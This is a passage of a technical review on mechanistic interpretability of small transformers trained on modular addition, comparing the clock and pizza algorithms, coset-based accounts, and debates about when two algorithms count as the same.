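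The companions mattered less as training went on. After 600 epochs, removing one from a constant-attention network lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Removing the companions from the fully trained Model A only lowered it from 100 to 99.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early to compensate for the main circles' weak spots, and that weight decay then makes them largely redundant. They do not reconcile the 99.7 per cent for Model A with the 91.4 per cent they report for three circles.

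Yip and colleagues found that the same correction can remain important in a finished network. About 84 per cent of the units in their networks also responded to a weaker wave at double the unit's main frequency, which contributes a term of the same form as the correction. In their main network, the clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the logits and the pizza formula for only 86 per cent, even though the network had constant attention. When they counted only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the figures were 85 per cent for the clock and 99 per cent for the pizza. They used much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues, which may be why the correction remained important.

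This result makes logits weaker evidence of which algorithm a network uses. A network can add its two input embeddings and double the angle of their midpoint, as the pizza algorithm does, and still produce logits that look more like the clock algorithm's.

### Changing the attention and the width

Models A and B differ only in whether attention is constant, so Zhong and colleagues also trained networks in between. They mixed constant and ordinary attention in a proportion they call the attention rate, where 0 means constant attention and 1 means ordinary attention. They used the two measures to classify these networks. If the measures disagreed, they took low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of a pizza, while high gradient symmetricity could rule out a clock.

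In single-layer networks 128 numbers wide, low attention rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks. Across widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate before they mostly learned clocks. Plotted by width and attention rate, the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line. The researchers attribute this to the linear layers, which become more capable in a wider network because they handle longer lists of numbers. Attention still blends those lists using single numbers as proportions, so extra width favours the pizza, which relies less on attention.

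The trend suggests that a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. At a width of 1,024, training produced, after several attempts, a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, both typical of the pizza algorithm. Networks with ordinary attention can therefore learn this algorithm, but this single success doesn't show that they commonly do.

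Not every network was clearly a clock or a pizza, although the paper's introduction describes sharp transitions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks are hybrids that use some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. One network with ordinary attention also showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later recomputed both measures for many more networks and found that neither measure always separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention.

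Networks still divided into pizzas and clocks when the researchers replaced ReLU with a smoother activation function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings or added an equals sign. Changing how the network combined the embeddings had a larger effect. In networks without attention, adding the embeddings produced pizza-like results, especially with an extra layer. Placing them end to end instead produced very high distance irrelevance. When the researchers isolated the circles in one of these end-to-end networks, its logits resembled the clock's pattern but didn't quite match it. The researchers left these networks for later study.

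### Networks without circles

The comparison of pizzas and clocks covers only a minority of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained. Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle, but only 34.31 per cent of the single-layer networks had circular embeddings by the researchers' test. The share was 9.95 per cent with two layers, 11.55 with three and 6.08 with four. All these networks got every unseen sum right. When the researchers plotted the non-circular embeddings, they saw lines and three-dimensional looping curves, but they did not identify the algorithms that used them.

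These figures suggest that there may be many more ways to do modular addition than the two analysed, but they depend on the test used to detect circles. The test used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. A network passed only if its first four components were almost pure waves, with an average score of at least 99.5 per cent. If two circles are about equally strong, a component can blend waves from both, and the network can fail the test even though both circles are present.

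*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), a study of how circles of different frequencies compete during training, reports that principal components only loosely approximate the circles that a Fourier transform finds. This might also explain the looping curves. Zhong and colleagues compare them to Lissajous curves, the shapes made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. A network with well-formed circles could produce such a curve if the plot combined components from two of them.

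## Whether these are really different algorithms

The looping curves that Zhong and colleagues saw in many embeddings appear to come from ordinary circles. McCracken and colleagues repeated the plots and used a Fourier transform to find the frequency of each component. In one network, the units fell into four groups, with frequencies 8, 25, 35 and 42. The points in a plot formed a circle when both components had the same frequency and a Lissajous curve when the frequencies differed. McCracken and colleagues say this explains all the non-circular embeddings. If so, the networks that failed the test for circles do contain them.

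This removes one reason to expect many more algorithms, but it still leaves two, the clock and the pizza. McCracken and colleagues argue that these are versions of one algorithm. Whether they are right depends partly on what makes two algorithms the same, and computer scientists don't agree on that even for ordinary programs.

### When two programs share an algorithm

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise rule for deciding whether two programs express the same algorithm. Programs in different languages might express the same algorithm, and programs that compute the same function might use different ones. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such rule exists.

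One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 10, the usual version divides 48 by 10 and keeps the remainder, 8. It then divides 10 by 8, which leaves 2, and 8 by 2, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 2. An older version only subtracts. It subtracts 10 from 48 four times to get 8, then 8 from 10 to get 2, then 2 from 8 three times, which leaves both numbers at 2. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 10 nearest to 48 is 50, which is 2 away, so this version reaches 2 without producing the 8.

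People call all three Euclid's algorithm. Euclid described the subtraction version, but most people asked for his algorithm give the one with division. There are also good reasons to call these two different, since the subtraction version takes more steps and a child who hasn't learned division could still use it. But on a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the first two versions become the same program.

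Blass and colleagues think that whether two algorithms are the same depends on why someone is asking. A person running a program on a small device may count two versions as different because one needs more memory. A mathematician using the algorithm in a proof cares about the idea behind it and may ignore the difference in memory.

Even for one person with one purpose, small differences between algorithms can add up. Blass sorts exam papers by splitting the pile into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks in pairs. If each stack holds one paper, this is mergesort. If a single stack holds the whole pile, it is insertion sort. Few people would say that going from stacks of four to stacks of five creates a new algorithm, but enough changes of that size turn mergesort into insertion sort. Zhong and colleagues' networks between constant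 and ordinary attention form a similar series. Intermediate cases don't show that the algorithms at the two ends of a series are the same.

*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) describes the two extreme standards for deciding whether programs share an algorithm. Under the finest, every program is its own algorithm. Under the coarsest, all programs that compute the same function share one. Yanofsky chooses a standard between them and accepts that where to draw the line is a subjective decision. Either extreme would settle the question about neural networks by definition. Networks with different random starts have different weights, so under the finest standard no two would share an algorithm and the universality hypothesis would be false. Under the coarsest, the hypothesis would be true of all networks that give the right answers, including one that had memorised the whole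 table.

*When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which has the same title as the earlier paper, proposes measuring a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The distance depends on the chain of changes needed to turn one program into the other without altering what it computes. A distance would suit a gradual series like the exam papers, although someone would still have to decide how large a distance makes two algorithms different.

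The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn faced a similar problem when he compared computer models with human minds. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), he called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. One test of strong equivalence is whether both systems take longer on the same problems. A small transformer does the same amount of work for every sum, so timing can't help here, but its margins vary from sum to sum and can serve a similar purpose.

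As Zhong and colleagues describe them, the clock and the pizza are different algorithms by Pylyshyn's standard, because only the clock has to multiply the waves for a and b. McCracken and colleagues dispute that trained networks divide into clocks and pizzas, and they describe the shared procedure at a more abstract level.

### Finding a sum from its remainders

Their account starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace one large modular sum with several smaller ones. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, we can add them modulo 7 and modulo 13, the factors of 91. Modulo 7, the numbers are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 modulo 13.

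The answer must therefore be one of the numbers below 91 that leave 3 when divided by 7:

3, 10, 17, 24, 31, 38, 45, 52, 59, 66, 73, 80, 87

It must also be one of those that leave 10 when divided by 13:

10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75, 88

Only 10 is on both lists, and it is the right answer, since 50 + 51 is 101, which is 10 more than 91. The theorem guarantees that exactly one number will be on both lists because 7 and 13 have no common factor other than 1. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

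A network can represent such cosets with circles. At frequency 13, each step covers 13/91, or one seventh, of a turn, so the 91 numbers fall on only seven points, and numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 7 share a point. At frequency 7, they fall on thirteen points, one for each remainder modulo 13. A ReLU unit can pick out one of these points if the network adds a fixed negative amount to its wave so that only the peak stays above zero. The right answer is then the only candidate that gets full support from units of both frequencies.

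McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn this exact procedure whenever the modulus could be factored. Their networks did favour frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, but a network often learned only one of these, alongside several others that gave no exact cosets. Units at the other frequencies seemed to behave the same way, so the researchers looked for a version of the theorem that covered both kinds of frequency.

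### The approximate version

Comparing 66 with 67 shows what changes when the modulus is prime. At frequency 11 modulo 66, six steps make exactly one full turn, so 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60 share a point on the circle. At the same frequency modulo 67, six steps fall 1/67 of a turn short, so those numbers land on neighbouring points. McCracken and colleagues call a stretch of neighbouring points like this an approximate coset.

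Approximate cosets can narrow down an answer much as exact ones do. Suppose a network adds modulo 59 using frequencies 17 and 22, and the right answer is 10. At frequency 17, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, so 10 and the two nearest points on each side are 55, 3, 10, 17 and 24. At frequency 22, neighbours differ by 8, and the five points are 53, 2, 10, 18 and 26. Again, only 10 is on both lists. A real network has no sharp cutoff between candidates on and off a list, because a candidate's score falls gradually with its distance from the right answer on the circle.

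The researchers call the general procedure the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. A network that follows it uses a few frequencies and has units with waves at each one. Different units respond to different approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the logits combine their responses.

Their bound on the number of frequencies comes from this formula:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

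Here m is the number of frequencies, n is the modulus and ln is the natural logarithm. The network's frequencies are random, and ρ is the probability that the right answer beats every wrong answer by more than a share δ of the top score. For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.65, so five frequencies suffice. The right answer then scores 5, and there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it beats every wrong answer by more than 0.5. Seven frequencies suffice for a modulus ten times as large, and nine for one a hundred times as large.

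The proof is partly heuristic. It replaces each cosine with an approximation that is accurate only when the angle is near a full turn, and it assumes that all the frequencies count equally. The formula also uses the clock's scores, which lack the factor that makes a pizza's scores depend on the distance between a and b. The result therefore describes how well a set of frequencies can separate the candidates, but not how a network computes their scores.

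McCracken and colleagues trained networks with constant attention, ordinary attention and no attention, on moduli from single digits to several thousand. In all three designs, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, which fitted the prediction well. The exception was networks with a single layer and no learned embedding, which used every available frequency.

The researchers also tested their claim that nearly every unit in the first layer after the embeddings or attention receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency. They replaced the units with fitted sums of these waves in networks with one to four layers, over a wide range of training settings. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in a large share of these settings. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b, which the first layer had mostly not produced.

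This is good evidence that many networks use waves in a similar way. It is weaker evidence that they share an algorithm, because an approximate coset is defined so broadly that it can be a stretch of any length round the circle. The researchers also note that any unit with a regular wave satisfies their theorem about cosets, so saying that a unit responds to an approximate coset adds little to saying that it carries a wave.

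The description rules out both a lookup table and adding in the usual way and then subtracting the modulus. But it doesn't specify how a network gets from separate waves for a and b to waves for their sum, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues regard that difference as a matter of implementation.

Blass and colleagues describe a way of talking that may explain part of the disagreement. Someone who finally understands a detailed program might say that it is "just the same as" a more abstract one, meaning that it implements the abstract one. But different programs can implement the same abstract one. Mergesort and insertion sort, for example, both implement the instruction to put a list in order. So the clock and the pizza could both implement the approximate theorem and still be different algorithms.

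In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their shared solution at Marr's computational level, which describes what a system computes. They explain that they use the word "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, whereas earlier researchers used it for the calculation at one frequency. Under those definitions, both sides could be right.

### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who include five of the same researchers, examined the step that the approximate theorem leaves open. They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and recorded each unit's input to ReLU for every pair of numbers modulo 59. If a group has 100 units, each pair gives 100 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in 100-dimensional space. The researchers asked what shape these points form.

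Their main theorem gives the answer for units that receive a sum of two waves. As before, write x for the angle of a and y for the angle of b. A unit then receives cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed shifts, or phases, that the unit has learned for its two inputs. If the two phases are equal, the sum becomes:

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = (cos x + cos y) cos φ − (sin x + sin y) sin φ

Only cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y depend on the inputs. These sums are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so if each unit's phases for a and b are equal, the points lie on a flat disc, however many units there are. If the phases for a and b are independent, the units depend on all four of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines flattens the torus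 into the disc.

The clock would need cos(x + y) and sin(x + y) at this stage, which would put the points on a single circle. Neither case of the theorem allows this, and the researchers conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". The theorem alone can't establish that, because it assumes that every unit receives a sum of separate waves, which already excludes the clock's products. The conclusion therefore depends on what trained networks do.

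Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one frequency group in each of Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a disc. Model B was supposed to be the clock, but its units were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza. In a network that placed the two embeddings end to end, four dimensions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation, as one would expect from a torus.

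To check this on a larger scale, the researchers found the pair of numbers, a and b, that most activated each unit in four designs: constant attention, ordinary attention, and two networks without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that places them end to end. A unit with equal phases should respond most when a equals b. They then measured how much the distributions of these pairs differed, on a scale where 0 means identical.

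The distance between the networks with constant and ordinary attention was about 0.02, or 0.03 according to the appendix. The additive network was about 0.10 from constant attention and 0.12 from ordinary attention. Using each unit's average position instead of its peak reduced these two distances to 0.06 and 0.07. The end-to-end network was farther from all the others, at 0.17 to 0.29 on the peak-based measure. So the two kinds of attention produced very similar units, though all the differences were statistically significant.

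In the main text, this comparison covers 703 networks drawn from all four designs, but the appendices describe 703 networks of each design, which would make 2,812. Either number is large enough to support the general pattern, but the discrepancy makes the exact figures harder to trust.

The researchers also looked at networks with up to three layers and told the shapes apart by counting their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one and a torus has two. The additive network and both kinds of attention network mostly had discs in the first layer, followed by discs or circles. The end-to-end network went directly from a torus in the first layer to a circle. Some of the discs near the output were probably circles, because the counting method tends to miss small holes.

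These results make it hard to argue that networks with ordinary attention generally run a pure clock. But the clock's middle step, multiplying waves, seems to occur in trained networks and to perform only part of the computation. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer units in the networks with ordinary attention also received a wave in a + b, which the clock's multiplication produces. They describe the attention as a weak source of nonlinearity. This fits with Nanda and colleagues' finding that only two of their four attention heads multiplied waves.

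The two older measures also separate the two kinds of attention more than the paper's summary suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated gradient symmetricity for every combination of a, b and c instead of a sample. Their table gives a distance of 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. They nonetheless conclude that the two kinds of attention are very close on every measure. They also write that both kinds are far from adding the two embeddings, even though their main result is that both produce the disc that comes from adding them.

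Part of this conflict may come from the distance measure, which reflects how easily two groups of networks can be told apart. Two tight clusters can be far apart on this measure even when their scores are close. That could explain why constant attention, which adds the embeddings by design, is so far from the additive network. It is less likely to explain the gap between the two kinds of attention, since Models A and B had very different scores for gradient symmetricity.

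The two teams also examine different parts of the network. Zhong and colleagues identify the pizza by the pattern in the logits, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify networks by what enters the first layer of units. Yip and colleagues' main network started from a disc but produced logits that look more like the clock's. Model B may be another example.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as one class of shape because flattening a torus gives a disc. But flattening loses information, since 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 are different points on the torus and become the same point on the disc. A circle that records only a and ignores b is also a flattened torus, so by this test a representation that is useless for addition would belong to the same class.

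The researchers also propose that all four designs approximate the same map, which takes the sines and cosines of x and y to those of x + y. That map is modular addition written in terms of angles, so sharing it means only that the networks compute the same function. The steps in between, which are what most people mean by an algorithm, still differ.

The answer therefore changes with the standard:

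| What has to match | Constant and ordinary attention | Adding embeddings and placing them end to end | Any of these and a lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers | Same | Same | Same |
| The approximate remainder theorem | Same | Same | Different |
| The shape in the first layer | Nearly the same | Different | Different |
| The pattern in the logits | Usually different | Different | Different |
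| The weights | Different | Different | Different |

The middle rows are the useful ones, and which one to use depends on the purpose, as Blass and colleagues suggest. Knowing that an unfamiliar network probably uses waves at a few frequencies helps a researcher decide what to look for in it. Predicting which sums have the narrowest margins requires knowing whether the scores depend on the distance between a and b, so for that purpose the clock and the pizza are different algorithms.

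### Combining rearrangements

Researchers disagree about the algorithm not only for modular addition but also for a task Chughtai and colleagues studied, combining two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then another. The order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai and colleagues' explanation extends the clock algorithm. They propose that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one rearrangement after the other. The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and gives the highest score to the candidate answer whose matrix best matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and multiplying them adds the angles.

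*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains such networks through cosets. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the card in position 1 to position 3, and the second moves the card in position 3 to position 5. Together they move the first card to position 5. Only 24 of the 120 possible answers do this, and those 24 form a coset. Following the other cards gives more cosets, and only the correct answer belongs to all of them. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, in which each remainder also narrows down the possible answers.

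The two explanations are hard to tell apart because their mathematics overlaps. If a unit detects where the first card ends up, its activity can also be written as a combination of entries from the matrices, plus a constant. Finding that pattern in a network is therefore compatible with both explanations, so researchers also have to show how the network uses it.

McCracken and colleagues side with Stander and colleagues, whose work they say refutes the claim that Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm is universal. That work also supports their own view, since approximate cosets include exact ones. They add an objection from modular addition, where under some training conditions they didn't find the entries of rotation matrices in the embeddings. They think the embeddings instead contain scaled projections of those matrices, with a different phase for each unit. This corrects the first step of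 the matrix account but keeps the link between the network's waves and rotations.

They did not themselves train networks on rearrangements, and their conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in all tasks of this kind goes well beyond their evidence. They acknowledge that modular addition with a prime modulus and the rearrangement of objects are two extremes, and that they haven't studied the many cases between them.

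In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to combine the matrix and coset accounts. They also tested their explanation by turning it into a proof that the network's accuracy cannot be lower than a certain value. This test is stricter than checking how well a formula fits the network's numbers, because a vague or incomplete explanation would give a poor guarantee or none. The proof does not rule out that a different explanation could support an equally good guarantee.

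### Several explanations of one network

Even for a single network, researchers can find several explanations that all pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with a network that computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and is the same as addition modulo 2. Their main example had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit.

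They first looked for parts of the network that still gave the right answers when they removed everything else, and found 85 such circuits. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning each of its units a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched the unit's activity. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of computing XOR from simpler operations and looking for units in the network that could represent the intermediate results of each. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching one or the other to its units.

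The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations, perhaps because each unit was then more constrained.

It is unclear how far this applies to modular addition with a larger modulus. XOR has only four inputs, so many incompatible descriptions can fit the same behaviour. Nanda and colleagues' network had 12,769 possible input pairs, and its waves had a regular form that would be unlikely to arise by accident. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at a larger scale should have to show why.

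Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found similar results in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The model had to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. This produced two subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections.

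The researchers then found 20 such subnetworks, and the set of connections that all of them shared kept shrinking. They also found a subnetwork with just three connections. None of the three was essential, since the researchers could remove any one of them and still find another subnetwork that did the task well. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found this way is one of many possible mechanisms and that researchers shouldn't call it *the* mechanism for the task.

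But a subnetwork that can do a task alone may not be what the full model uses. When the researchers removed the smaller subnetwork and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The other subnetwork had lost only 96 of its connections. It could do the task alone, but evidently not with the rest of the model's connections active. Some of the mechanisms may therefore be products of the search.

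These findings weaken both sides of the argument about the clock and the pizza. If one network can have several valid explanations, finding different explanations for two networks doesn't prove that they work differently. An explanation that fits both networks doesn't prove that they work the same way either, because another valid explanation might reveal a difference between them.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to accept several explanations as long as each helps predict or control what the network does. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. The other is to set a stricter standard for explanations, for example by requiring researchers to account for everything in the network and give a reason for any part left out. Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't be enough, because simplicity did not single one out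 in their experiments.

A stricter standard would have mattered for the clock. Nanda and colleagues' deletions showed that their network depended on a few waves, but a pizza network would have failed in the same way. The deletions therefore could not show which of the two algorithms the network was using.

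## What decides which solution a network learns

The training data do not determine which algorithm a network learns, or even whether it learns addition. Nanda and colleagues used addition modulo 113 and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network never received answers for the other 8,939 pairs, and each could have any of 113 answers, so 113 to the power of 8,939 functions fit the training data perfectly. Addition is one of these functions, and a network that has memorised its examples computes another, which matches addition on every training example but on hardly any of the remaining pairs.

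The general term for this problem is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a threat to confidence in machine-learning systems. Two systems can pass all of a developer's checks and still behave differently in situations the checks didn't cover.

Even if a network learns addition, it could compute it with the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a complete lookup table. Both the function it learns and the algorithm it uses depend on weight decay, the architecture, the random starting weights and the learning rule (the method that turns errors into changes to the weights).

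### Filling in the rest of the table

The architecture excludes some functions before training starts. A network that adds the two embeddings must give the same answer to 3 + 6 and 6 + 3, which reduces the 8,939 open entries to about 3,180. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Once their network had memorised its examples, it also answered correctly when those pairs were reversed, but it failed on pairs it had seen in neither order. The architecture narrows the options only a little, because the number of ways to fill the remaining entries, 113 to the power of 3,180, still has more than 6,500 digits.

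Weight decay has more influence on which solution a network learns, because it favours networks with small weights. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the networks that fit the training examples by a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Many networks can meet this condition equally well, and they may give different answers for unseen pairs. But Gu and colleagues proved that for addition, even the worst of these networks gets almost every unseen sum right if the addition table is large enough, whatever fixed share of the table is used for training. The proof concerns an idealised end point of training, which real networks may not reach.

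A preference for small weights helps only if the table has a suitable pattern. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, points out that the overwhelming majority of possible tables are effectively random, so no network could predict their missing entries. Gu and colleagues proved a stricter version for Latin squares, which are tables, such as the addition table, in which every symbol occurs exactly once in each row and column. If a Latin square is chosen at random and is large enough, no learner given only the training entries can reliably predict even a small fixed share of the rest.

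They also trained networks on tables with 97 rows and columns. They trained 30 networks on addition tables with shuffled rows, columns and symbols, and all 30 generalised. They trained another 24 on Latin squares built from random pieces. These networks fitted their training examples but got less than 0.14 per cent of the unseen entries right, when guessing would get about 1 per cent. A network can do worse than guessing by repeating a symbol that already occurs in the same row or column, which is always wrong.

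A table that is easy for a network to learn may have a complicated formula. When Gu and colleagues wrote one of the shuffled addition tables as a polynomial modulo 97, the polynomial had 9,118 terms. Gromov describes the opposite case, which Power and colleagues had found earlier. The formula a³ + ab² + b has only three terms, but networks trained on more than 90 per cent of its table did not generalise.

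The strength of weight decay can change which function a network learns from the same data. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained networks on 80 per cent of an addition table after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random numbers. Without weight decay, the network learned all its training examples, including the wrong ones, and got none of the unseen sums right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it still reproduced the wrong answers but got almost all the unseen sums right. At 0.0005 it generalised without reproducing the wrong answers, and at 0.001 training failed.

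Training can favour addition even without weight decay. Gromov trained networks on about half the table using plain gradient descent, the simplest learning rule, with no weight decay, and they generalised. With too little data, they never generalised, however long he trained them.

The learning rule matters too. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on 60 per cent of the pairs modulo 31. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards through the network from each error to find how every weight contributed to it. Feedback alignment replaces the weights used in this backward pass with fixed random numbers. Under that rule and three others, the networks fitted all their training examples, but their accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs.

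Sager and colleagues traced the failure to combinations of weights that can change slightly without affecting any training answer. Weight decay normally shrinks these combinations, but a learning signal that doesn't follow the loss can keep building them up again. By their measure, the amount left at the end of training averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the learning rules that generalised, and between 26 and 135 for those that only memorised.

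### Why small weights favour waves

None of the training answers mentions a wave or a circle, so the choice of algorithm needs its own explanation. Gromov showed that waves can do the job by writing down a complete set of weights by hand. His network has no attention, and its units square their input instead of applying ReLU. As before, x, y and z are the angles of a, b and the candidate c at one frequency. Each unit receives cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ), where φ and ψ are its phases for the two inputs. Squaring this produces several waves, including:

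cos(x + y + φ + ψ)

The unit's output weight for c is cos(z + χ), where χ is its output phase. Multiplying the two waves gives half of cos(x + y − z + φ + ψ − χ), plus another term. If χ equals φ + ψ, the phases cancel and leave the clock's score, cos(x + y − z), so every unit of that frequency adds to the same score. The other products keep some combination of phases, and if the phases are random, these products largely cancel across many units.

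In the networks that Gromov trained, φ + ψ − χ clustered tightly around zero. Wider networks had more units for each frequency, with different phases, which made the cancellation more exact. But finding this solution in trained networks doesn't explain why training produces it.

One explanation comes from margins. Each logit in Gromov's network is a sum of products of three weights, so doubling all the weights multiplies every logit, and the margin, by eight without changing any answer. Comparing margins fairly therefore requires fixing the size of the weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that in the network with the largest margin under such a limit, each unit uses a single frequency. The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) units, or 448 for a modulus of 113, and uses a non-standard measure of weight size.

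Large margins also help with unseen sums. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proved an upper limit on the share of unseen sums that a network of this kind gets wrong. The limit falls as the number of training examples rises, and as the margin rises relative to the cube of a measure of weight size. The cube is needed because doubling the weights multiplies the margin by eight. Small weights and large margins are therefore one explanation for both choices, since they favour solutions made of waves and make it more likely that the solution is correct on unseen sums.

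*Beyond Neural Collapse* compares the circle with the arrangement that theory predicts for ordinary classification, in which the answers are as far apart as possible. That arrangement takes 96 dimensions for 97 answers, whereas a circle takes two. The wider separation improves the loss by a bounded amount, but its extra penalty under weight decay grows in proportion to the number of answers. The circle therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty once weight decay exceeds a threshold, which falls as the number of answers rises. This argument assumes a single circle, while most trained networks use several, so it explains their use of few dimensions better than their exact form.

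### Competition between frequencies

He and colleagues followed the process during ordinary training. Their main networks had 512 ReLU units and learned addition modulo 23 from the whole addition table, with no sums held out. Each unit ended up with one frequency, and together the units covered all 11, as in McCracken and colleagues' single-layer networks without a learned embedding.

The two inputs shared their weights, so their phases φ and ψ were equal, and each unit's output phase was twice its input phase, as Gromov's condition requires. To analyse the result, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring after training, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. When they used cubing instead, accuracy fell to 3.6 per cent, about what guessing would give. Squaring works because it gives the same output for a number and its negative, as the useful part of ReLU does, whereas cubing does not.

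With squaring, one unit's contribution to the logit for c is proportional to:

cos²((x − y)/2) · [cos(x + y − z) + 2 cos(z + 2φ) + cos(x + y + z + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the clock's score. The other two are noise, and one of them can be twice as large as the score, so a single unit is unreliable. But the phases of units with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when the network adds up the units' outputs. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

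The factor in front is the square of the pizza algorithm's factor, and it does not cancel. It creates false peaks at double each input. For 3 + 6 modulo 23, if all 11 frequencies count equally, the right answer, 9, scores 10.5 on a common scale. The false peaks at 6 (3 + 3) and 12 (6 + 6) each score 4.75, and every other candidate scores −1. The network still gets the answer right, but the false peaks halve its margin over the next-highest candidate.

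A unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues describe the early growth of each one with two equations:

rate of change of α = 2pαβ cos D

rate of change of β = pα² cos D

Here α is the strength of the frequency in the unit's input weights, and β is its strength in the output weights. D is the misalignment, twice the input phase minus the output phase. Training moves D towards zero, and both strengths grow faster as D shrinks. Each strength also speeds up the other's growth, so a frequency with a small early lead over another gains a large one. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned and have the same balance between α and β, but one starts 10 per cent stronger. Under these equations, when the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold, so the first is now 11 times as strong.

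The strengths and phases set by the random start therefore largely determine which frequency wins in each unit. This explains why Nanda and colleagues' networks learned mostly different frequencies from different random starts. The theory of He and colleagues assumes small starting weights, squaring units and training on the whole table, although their experiments with ReLU showed the same pattern. They also showed that, under these conditions, early training amounts to raising the average gap between the right answer's logit and all the logits, which connects early training to the result on margins.

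With a quarter of the pairs held out and weight decay added, the same competition between frequencies first led the network to memorise. Several frequencies grew inside each unit and together fitted the training examples. Weight decay then removed the losing frequencies, and accuracy on unseen sums rose.

Wang and colleagues object that this theory analyses the weights as waves from the outset, so it can't explain why waves are the right thing to look for. They start from the statistics of the training data instead. In a complete addition table, every answer is equally common for a given a, so knowing a alone doesn't help predict the answer. The relationship between b and the answer matters because, for a fixed a, the answer is always b shifted a steps round the circle. A shift changes a wave's phase but not its frequency, so each frequency grows on its own in the early equations.

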